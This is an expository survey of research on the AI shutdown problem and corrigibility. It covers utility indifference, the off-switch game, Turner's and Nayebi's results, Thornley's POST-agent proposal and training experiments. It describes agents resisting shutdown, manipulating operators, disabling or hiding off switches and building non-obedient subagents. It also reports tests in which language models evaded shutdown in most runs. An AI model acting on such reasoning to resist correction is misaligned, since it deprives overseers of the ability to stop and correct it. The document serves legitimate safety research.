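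Soares and colleagues prove both parts of this in a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent will take an otherwise worse action to make a press less likely if the value of shutdown is low enough, or more likely if the value is high enough. In the example, a shutdown value of exactly 10 removes both incentives. But if the agent then wins a lottery, it may expect a value of 50 from continuing to run, which again gives it a reason to block the button.

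In their view, penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button don't solve the problem either. An agent that still gains by avoiding shutdown has a reason to search for methods the penalties don't cover.

### Utility indifference and what it costs

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already proposed a way to keep the two values equal. In the paper's example, an AI is rigged with explosives, and a person is ready to set them off at the first hint of betrayal. If the AI wanted to survive, it would take control of the detonator before doing anything else, but it would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding.

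For the shutdown button, the method adds a correcting term to the value of shutdown. The term is the utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the utility it expects if somebody does. In the example, the term is 10 − 2 = 8, so both branches are worth 10. After the lottery win, the term is 48 and both branches are worth 50. The agent still shuts down when the programmers press the button, because the term adds the same amount to the value of every action it could take at that point. It also won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

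The drawback is that the agent won't give up any utility to keep the button working. Suppose it is about to write software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would lower its utility by 1 unit.

| Software | Value if nobody presses | Value if somebody presses | Correcting term | Corrected value of a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
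| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button because the correcting term fully compensates it for the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however large the harm. They see a conflict between wanting the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour and wanting it to act exactly like a normal maximiser until someone presses the button.

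The other example is a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss has an expected utility of 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the correcting term raises the expected utility with a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after tails could make the coin land heads. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after any bad outcome, so that the programmers would shut it down.

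Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might fix this second fault but that the first would be harder to fix. They wrote that perhaps no simple combination of a normal utility function and a shutdown one would meet all five requirements, but they did not prove that every utility function fails. They also pointed out that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

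In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) gives the agent the power to refuse a shutdown or a change of goal at no cost. The agent's immediate reward for each action is the value it predicts the action would have if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose a robot expects 10 from walking straight to its target and refusing any shutdown, and 9 from a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Walking straight earns 10 whether or not it refuses, so the bonus makes accepting the better choice. The agent would gain nothing from the arm in the coin example, because the counterfactual prediction is made as if it ignored the button.

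Hudson proves that this makes the agent accept updates without losing performance before a request arrives. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its immediate reward and that sabotaging the update channel reduces that reward at least slightly. Agents that build other agents need an extension of the method.

### Indifference against sensible betting

An agent with Armstrong's correcting term also makes terrible bets about its own shutdown. Audere (2023), in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proved that any agent indifferent to an event will have trouble of this kind. The proof uses two conditions:

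- Weak indifference: if one action is better than another when the event happens, and also better when it doesn't, the agent prefers it.
- Sane pure bets: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent should be indifferent to who wins. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on the outcome. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country he visits has a 10 per cent chance of winning. A correct bet pays 1, and he charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

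| Courier visits | Bet on | If Northland wins | If Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Sane betting requires the agent to prefer the second row to the first and the fourth to the third. Weak indifference requires it to prefer the third to the second, because 0 is greater than −0.1 and 1 is greater than 0.9, and the first to the fourth for the same reason. These four preferences are circular. Audere shows how to build such a case for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes, so an agent without circular preferences must violate one of the conditions in some case.

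An agent with the correcting term would accept unreasonable bets. For example, it would take a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses its button and destroys a million if somebody does, however likely a press is, because the term would offset the loss.

It isn't obvious that a designer should want either condition. One reader of the proof imagined an AI tasked with raising human intelligence. It could run careful trials or release a virus that works faster and also makes people love the AI. Nobody would press the button in either case, so sane betting favours the virus. Another reader objected to indifference, arguing that a corrigible agent should want to shut down when its users want it to.

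### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent of that kind by dropping the condition that it knows its own utility function. A robot tries to maximise a human's utility without being sure what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off has a utility of 0.

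Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is almost sure the action is good. This result depends on the human's decision tracking her utility. The robot would have no reason to preserve a switch that was triggered at random, for example by lightning.

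If she makes the wrong decision at a rate e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this is 2, the same as acting. With these payoffs, the robot waits only if her error rate is lower than the probability it assigns to the action being bad. If it were 99 per cent sure that the action was good, it would act alone whenever her error rate was above 1 per cent, and if it were certain, it would do so at any error rate above zero.

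Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but the robot would then choose worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions available.

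### Later limits on deference

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that a small chance of error can be enough to make an assistant act without asking. Suppose the assistant thinks a hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking it outright is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer misleads the assistant with probability ε, because of a bad line, a lie or self-deception, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. When ε is above about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking.

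The assistant would still be willing to hear her answer, as long as it didn't have to obey. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would listen and then book the hotel whatever she said. Neth also doubts that every AI would value the information. The theorem that free information never lowers expected utility assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to have the information, and exact updating is computationally intractable.

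One reply is that a robot with good judgement should sometimes overrule people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result that a robot which infers an imperfect human's preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal orders. Neth answers that this makes safety depend on the robot's prior beliefs about what she wants, although the game was meant to avoid the need to get the robot's goals exactly right. To interpret her pressing the switch, the robot also needs a planner, which is a model of how her preferences lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the robot can't work out the planner from her behaviour alone.

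Soares and colleagues raised a similar worry a year before the game appeared. They imagined an AI that maximises people's internal satisfaction but doesn't know how to produce it. The AI would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it gives no weight to the possibility that they want something other than satisfaction.

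Private information can also make it best for the robot to act alone, even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and only the human knows whether her operating system is version 1 or version 2. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on version 1 and −1 on version 2. New code is worth −5 on version 1, where it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2. If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2, for an average of 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, for an average of 7/4.

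If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer to a rational human who knows everything it knows. However, giving the human only some of the missing information can make the best assistant defer less often.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the game. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent with any concern for people would often comply. Anyone who argues that it would resist even then must assume that it is badly confused about what people want or hardly cares about them. The drug-dispensing AI is confused in this way, so the disagreement is partly about how likely such an agent is.

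The tests that Thorstad reviews don't settle the question. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. This suggests the models were mostly trying to finish the task, though nothing serious was at stake in the experiment.

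### Turner's argument

The alignment researcher Alex Turner asked whether any fixed utility function could make an agent accept whatever correction its operators choose. In Turner's model, an agent ends up in one of three places, A, B or C, and its reward depends only on which one. The operators are about to give it a new policy that leads to a place of their choice. The agent can disable the correction and go wherever it likes.

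Suppose A is worth 3, B 2 and C 1. If the operators want to send the agent to B, it gets 2 by accepting the correction and 3 by disabling it. If they want to send it to A, it gets 3 either way. An agent that disables the correction can still go to whichever place is worth most, so no reward function of this kind makes accepting strictly better. The agent is willing to accept all three corrections only if the three places are worth the same, in which case it has no reason to prefer one place to another.

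A designer could instead let the reward depend on whether the operators corrected the agent. If every place is worth 5 after a correction and at most 3 without one, the agent always accepts correction. But if the operators weren't planning to correct it, it has a reason to manipulate them into it, just like the agent that valued shutdown too highly. An expected-utility maximiser ranks final outcomes the same way in every environment, but corrigibility seems to require a ranking that changes with what the operators would have done if the agent hadn't influenced them.

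One way out is therefore to let the reward depend on the environment. Turner's own proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with what would happen if it did nothing. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, preventing the shutdown changes that ability greatly and so incurs a large penalty. Turner reports that this works only in a narrow range of cases, such as when the shutdown is immediate. Turner has since rejected the idea that the rewards used in training specify a system's goal. On this later view, the argument applies to an agent that maximises a reward function, but training with rewards need not produce such an agent.

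Turner's model also suggests that corrigibility is rare. Of the ways to assign three different rewards to the three places, only a third make a correction to A optimal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that counting possible value functions, as this argument does, reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. The objection doesn't affect the incoherence argument, which involves no counting.

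### Nayebi's no-go result and ranked values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function meets all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment with these three features:

- The agent can switch itself off, after which it gets a reward of 0 for ever.
- It can tamper with its rewards, replacing all later ones with a constant more than twice the largest normal reward.
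- Some states are catastrophic for people, but the reward function gives them a positive number.

If normal rewards go up to 1, for example, tampering might give a reward of 3 at every step. Even a catastrophe gives more reward than being off, and tampering gives the most. The result depends heavily on these features. Fixing the value of shutdown at 0 leaves no room for a correcting term, and the third feature makes the reward function wrong by assumption where it matters most. Still, a designer who trains a reward function from data can't easily rule out such mistakes.

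Nayebi's answer is to give the agent five separate values in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty based on attainable utility preservation.
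5. The task itself, with a limit on how much it can be worth.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five values, with weights far enough apart that the lower-ranked values can't outweigh deference. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, weights of 43, 30, 22 and 21 on the other four, starting with deference, can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting alone raises deference by 2, which adds 86 to the sum. The agent could lose at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 on truthfulness, caution and the task together.

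This is still a single sum, so it must avoid the no-go result through what it rewards. The agent gets credit for waiting, whatever the outcome. The one-step game also gives the agent no way to tamper with its rewards. In a revised version presented in January 2026, Nayebi adds a penalty for the agent changing its own values.

Nayebi proves that in a single round of an off-switch game with private information, the best policy under these weights always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and otherwise pursues the task. A second theorem covers agents that learn values with some error and plan imperfectly, and shows that the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors. A third extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents. These results don't cover an agent that an attacker has modified, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure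 can decide whether such an agent will stay corrigible.

Unlike the robot in the original game, this agent waits even for a human who makes mistakes. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still be harmful. To show that people benefit on average, Nayebi also assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever, given what she knows, she expects its action to be worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown is not itself harmful on average.

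Finite weights suffice here because the task has a maximum value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible, whatever the task is worth. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises the proof, an ordinary utility scale can't express this rule, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward. Obedience needs strict priority, meaning that no amount of success at the task makes up for even a tiny chance of disobedience. This violates the continuity axiom, whereas Elliott Thornley has proposed giving up the completeness axiom. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent required to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

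## Thornley's three shutdown theorems and the proposal to drop completeness

The proposal to drop completeness responds to three theorems in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024). Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues had shown that expected-utility maximisers often have an incentive to interfere with the button. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents and state conditions under which they act on that incentive.

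The theorems concern trajectories (complete sequences of situations and actions) and lotteries over trajectories. They also rely on a distinction between two ways of lacking a preference, indifference and preferential gaps. If a customer is indifferent between pistachio ice cream and mint, any improvement to the mint makes her prefer it. If she has a preferential gap between them, she may still have no preference after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she likes mint with chips better than plain mint. Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

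| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | All three |
| Transitivity | If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z | All three |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what would follow each action and chooses accordingly | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care in itself whether it tried to influence the button | First |
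| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care about shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between | First |
| Better Chances | It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers | First |
| Completeness | It has no preferential gaps | Second and Third |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between trajectories with the same achievements at every step and the same time of shutdown | Third |
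| Patience | It will give up something now for enough of a gain later | Third |

### From a preference to an action

In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose it expects a 50 per cent chance of a press if it leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent one and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press. According to the theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one.

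The proof treats each action as a lottery over the same two outcomes, shutting down and carrying on. Leaving the button alone gives an even chance of each, and preventing a press gives a 90 per cent chance of carrying on. The agent doesn't care about touching the button for its own sake, so only these probabilities matter to it. If it prefers carrying on, it therefore prefers to prevent the press. The proof doesn't use completeness, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes.

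### Thirty-six pairs of trajectories

The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack such a preference. If an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and Option Set Independence, and has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers any improvement on X to Y. This is because completeness implies that the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and transitivity implies that if it prefers an option to X, it must also prefer that option to Y.

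Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short trajectory or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer, at least when the trajectories are equally long. Suppose it has no preference between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 4 in a long one. It must then prefer 5 facts in a long trajectory to 3 in a short one, and 3 in a short trajectory to 3 in a long one. For each of the 6 short trajectories, there can therefore be at most one long trajectory where the agent has no preference between the two, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one trajectory to the other, and trying to influence the button will often be a way to get the one it prefers.

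Thornley acknowledges that a real agent need not have such neat preferences. The argument requires only that the agent have many preferences between trajectories of the same length. It would not apply to an agent that could hardly tell good results from bad ones, but such an agent would be of little use.

### What a patient agent will pay

The Third Theorem shows that designers can't rely on a patient agent to leave the shutdown button alone just because interfering with it usually takes time and computing power that the agent could use for its task.

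Suppose the agent expects to discover 10 facts today and 10 tomorrow. It is patient enough to prefer 9 today and 12 tomorrow, and it would refuse 11 today and 8 tomorrow. Now compare the original plan with discovering 10 facts today and then shutting down. Completeness leaves three possibilities:

- The agent prefers to carry on. By transitivity, it also prefers 9 facts today and 12 tomorrow to 10 today followed by shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to prevent the shutdown.
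- It prefers to shut down. By transitivity, it prefers 10 facts today and then shutdown to 11 today and 8 tomorrow, so it would give up a fact today to cause the shutdown.
- It is indifferent. In this case both conclusions follow.

An agent can give up a lot to avoid shutdown. Thornley supposes that an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that it is indifferent between shutting down at once and shutting down after a day without discoveries. This agent would give up all 50 of today's facts to avoid shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

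### Which condition to break

For each condition, Thornley asks whether engineers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable. In the 2024 paper, no condition gets a clear yes to both questions.

Some of the conditions seem necessary for competence. An agent that broke Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and one that broke Better Chances would act senselessly under uncertainty. Engineers might be able to train a useful agent that breaks transitivity, or one that cares when probability shifts among things between which it is indifferent, but Thornley doesn't see how either violation would keep the agent shutdownable. Armstrong's utility indifference breaks Option Set Independence and has the drawbacks that Soares and colleagues found.

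Engineers could make an agent impatient by giving it less reward for later results. But an agent with even a little patience will sometimes give up reward to influence the shutdown button, and making it even less patient makes it less useful. This approach would work only if interfering with the button always required the agent to give up more reward than it was willing to lose.

The most natural condition to violate is Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, which would mean training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. But an agent punished for blocking the button might learn to dislike only that method. It could still mislead its operators, build a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. Even a general dislike of interfering might be outweighed if the agent met an opportunity far better than any in its training. Thornley concludes that such training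 can be at most part of the solution.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping the remaining condition, completeness. A complete agent can lack a preference about shutdown only when it values the short and long trajectories exactly equally, so even the smallest improvement to either creates a preference. An agent with incomplete preferences can instead have a preferential gap, a lack of preference that can persist after such an improvement.

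Thornley also expects a preferential gap between trajectories of different lengths to be easier to train than a dislike of resisting shutdown, because the agent doesn't have to learn to recognize resistance. Whether an action counts as resistance depends on what people want. An agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not.

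### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley calls the proposed condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 within each length, but it would have a gap in all 36 pairs of different-length trajectories. The ice-cream customer might prefer pistachio if the shop put raisins in the mint, but no change to a long trajectory, however large, would give a POST-agent a preference between it and a short one.

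The proposal defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. This seems to imply that a POST-agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

Thornley replies that outside simple test environments, an agent never chooses between options whose trajectory lengths are known for certain. For example, resisting shutdown might leave a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at the first step and a 99 per cent chance at the second, while allowing it might reverse these chances. Both lotteries include the same two lengths, so POST permits a preference between them. A competent agent should treat every length as possible after every action, because no evidence could change its mind about a length it had given zero probability.

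The argument that the agent will allow shutdown has four steps:

1. POST, together with three conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy, implies that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that include the same lengths.
2. A competent agent won't pay to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. Someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel.
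3. The agent therefore never pays to shift probability between trajectory lengths. This property is called Neutrality.
4. Resisting shutdown nearly always costs something, so the agent allows shutdown. This also assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one.

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips, and it can give up one paperclip now to make early shutdown much less likely.

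| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two actions separately for each trajectory length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it. The agent still has a goal its designers didn't want, so Thornley presents the proposal as an additional safeguard in case attempts to give it good goals fail.

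### The step to Neutrality+

Neutrality settles a choice only when one option is at least as good at every trajectory length and better at some length. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step. The first option is better if shutdown comes before the next step, and the second is better if it comes after, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. An agent with no rule for such choices would be bad at long-term work.

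Thornley therefore derives a stronger property, Neutrality+. An agent with this property computes each option's expected utility at each possible length and adds the results, ignoring how likely the option makes each length. In the example, taking $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

This step needs more conditions. Within each length, the agent's preferences must satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness. Utilities at different lengths need a common scale, which engineers would set by training the agent to be indifferent between particular mixed lotteries. Across lengths, the agent's preferences must be transitive. The agent must also be indifferent to swapping one part of a lottery for another if it is indifferent between the two parts and they give each length the same probability. The basic version assumes a finite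 number of possible lengths.

The proof takes an option X with a higher total score than Y. It constructs a lottery slightly worse than X whose total is still higher than Y's. It then moves utility from some lengths to others in small steps that leave the agent indifferent, until the lottery is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers X to the first lottery and prefers the last lottery to Y, so by transitivity it prefers X to Y.

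A Neutrality+ agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown at each moment, though its beliefs can be accurate. It also has complete preferences over the lotteries it meets in practice, because those lotteries all include the same lengths. The gaps matter during training, when the agent learns from them to ignore the probability of each length.

### Where a neutral agent still goes wrong

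Ignoring those probabilities can make an agent reckless. Suppose it can make $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will make another $100 at the next step if it hasn't been shut down. Its chance of being shut down before then is 1 per cent if it works and 99 per cent if it steals. Stealing brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down, so a neutral agent steals, even though the expected total for its user is about $3 from stealing and $100 from working. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let its operators shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about breaking the law.

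The recklessness need not extend to accidents. If "shutdown" means receiving a particular signal, being hit by a car disables a robot without changing the length of its trajectory, so the robot still has a reason to wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing the road.

Neutrality also does not prevent an agent from resisting shutdown when it gives up nothing by doing so. A paperclip-making agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley suggests installing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

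A harder case arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose that resisting and surviving would show that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. If both lengths use the same scale, resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 under Neutrality+ and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent resists. Thornley points out that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt, which would probably fail. This makes the case less alarming, but only if the agent draws that inference.

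Neutral agents may also commit themselves in advance, much like the agent that built an arm to press its own button after tails. In Thornley's example, a coin toss determines whether the agent could earn $3 at a late step. The agent can build a robot that will make early shutdown less likely if the $3 is available. The robot raises the agent's average earnings given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, and leaves them at $2 given early shutdown. The agent builds the robot if it is free, but under Neutrality+ it doesn't if the robot costs $1 at the first step. With equal scales, it would pay at most about 42 cents. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive, or at least easy to notice, because a neutral agent won't pay to hide them. How expensive they would be for software is an open question.

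A similar worry concerns subagents, new agents that an agent builds to help it. Soares and colleagues required every such agent to obey shutdown commands, but Neutrality contains no such rule. Thornley replies that the easiest way to make a helper is to copy oneself, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. Making a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require retraining, so the first agent would have its own alignment problem to solve. This reply is weaker if other capable agents are already available, because Neutrality would give the agent no reason to avoid one that was easier to use than a copy.

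### Do incomplete preferences last?

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they lead to dominated choices, where an agent ends up with something worse than it could have had. The ice-cream customer could swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint. She has no preference against either swap, but she likes plain mint less than mint with chocolate chips. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to avoid such choices, and the theorems about complete agents would then apply to it.

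John Wentworth and David Lorell developed this objection in 2023. They described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that keeps what it has unless all its members agree to a change. Such an agent avoids the bad swaps but misses gains. Its members could all expect to do better by agreeing in advance to accept some changes that one member dislikes in return for others that it likes. An agent that followed this agreement would act as if its preferences were complete.

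A POST-agent can face this temptation too. Suppose a coin toss determines which offer it gets. After heads, it has a short trajectory worth 1 and can swap it for a long one worth 10. After tails, it has a long trajectory worth 1 and can swap it for a short one worth 10. If it keeps what it has in both cases, it gets 1 at either length. If it commits beforehand to both swaps, it gets 10 at either length, so Neutrality favours the commitment. An agent that has made this commitment will act after heads as if it preferred the long trajectory.

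Thornley answers the first part of the objection by noting that an agent can make a plan and stick to it. The customer could decide never to accept a flavour that she likes less than one she has given up, which would protect her without filling the gap. An engineer only needs to know that an agent can do this, even if some philosophers think it irrational to let past options affect a present choice. Sami Petersen formalised this reply in 2023 with a rule for choosing between plans. Petersen proved that an agent that follows the rule and foresees its options will not pursue a dominated plan, and argued that following the rule need not make the agent behave as if it had no gaps.

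These replies show that gaps need not lead to dominated choices. They don't fully answer Wentworth and Lorell, because in the coin example the best plan makes the agent choose one length over another. The resources needed to commit protect against this, as with the robot. Neutrality also violates the independence axiom, which gives an agent another possible reason to modify its preferences. Thornley expects such changes to be difficult, resource-intensive and easy for people to notice.

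In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon make a different argument for incompleteness, based on the preferences of the human who trains an AI system. Developers often ask her to pick the better of two answers and don't let her say that she can't compare them. If she picks at random, she may choose differently the next time, and the system will conclude that she makes mistakes. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer to a human who makes mistakes. Letting her say that she can't compare two answers removes this false evidence that she makes mistakes.

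Benavoli and colleagues reach Thornley's negative conclusion differently, by assuming that preferences about the shutdown instruction are independent of preferences about the task, so that the two utilities add up. Their solution is to give the instruction strict priority, which doesn't require gaps in the robot's preferences.

### Training agents to choose lengths at random

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to train POST-agents. The agent moves around a small grid and collects coins before its time runs out, and stepping on a button gives it more time. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, but it can reach a coin worth 4 only if it presses the button. A POST-agent should press the button in half of its runs and collect the most valuable coin it can reach whether or not it presses the button.

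An ordinary reward would teach the agent to always collect the larger coin. The researchers instead ran the agent through the same grid many times, with no memory of earlier runs, and gave it less reward for repeating a length. The reward for a coin of value c is λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m, where m is the most the agent could collect at the length it chose, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many earlier runs had the same length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

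For example, suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, the best coin is worth 0.9 at the long length and about 1.11 at the short one. An agent that remembered its earlier runs would alternate between lengths, but an agent without memory does best by choosing each length with equal probability. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this reward over more than one run is as neutral and as useful as possible.

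Neutrality here means the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.75 for a 79–21 split and 0 if the agent always makes the same choice. Usefulness means the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. An agent that collects the full value of 2 in a short run is therefore as useful as one that collects the full value of 4 in a long run.

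The 2024 experiment used a simple learning algorithm and a single grid, and the agents learned to be both neutral and useful. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the training carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids for 100 million steps and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. They used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. The PPO agents scored 0.74 on usefulness and 0.75 on neutrality, and the A2C agents scored 0.75 and 0.77. They were 11 and 18 per cent more useful, respectively, than agents trained on the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

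They also trained a language model on 400 written descriptions of similar choices, each with five possible answers. On new descriptions it scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality. A later write-up with the same title, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applies the training to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. High scores on both measures show that the reward can produce the right pattern when the lengths are known and the options are listed. The case for shutdownability also requires that an agent facing uncertain lengths won't accept a loss to change the probabilities of those lengths.

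### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems do little to show that AI systems would resist shutdown when it matters most. He limits the problem to cases where someone has asked the agent to stop and carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. He also drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, since people might welcome the agent shutting itself down in those cases.

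The First Theorem's setting contains no request to shut down. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that generally prefers to eat something disgusting but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had blocked the button after a request to shut down, so it would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation without any special training about buttons.

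Thornley worried that nobody could be sure such an attitude was general and strong enough. Thorstad answers that this matters only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which the theorems don't show. Both can be right, because Thornley wants an assurance that holds even if an agent's goals turn out badly, while Thorstad asks how likely that is.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar use a theorem to argue that an agent is likely to resist shutdown in a situation it never met in training. If a reward function makes shutting down the best option, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutting down worse than some other option, provided the agent is patient enough. If every reward function that fits the training is equally likely, resistance is at least as likely as shutdown, and it becomes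 more likely as the number of such states grows. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these reward functions are equally likely, because a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. Critics made the same objection to the no-free-lunch theorems, which weight every possible history equally.

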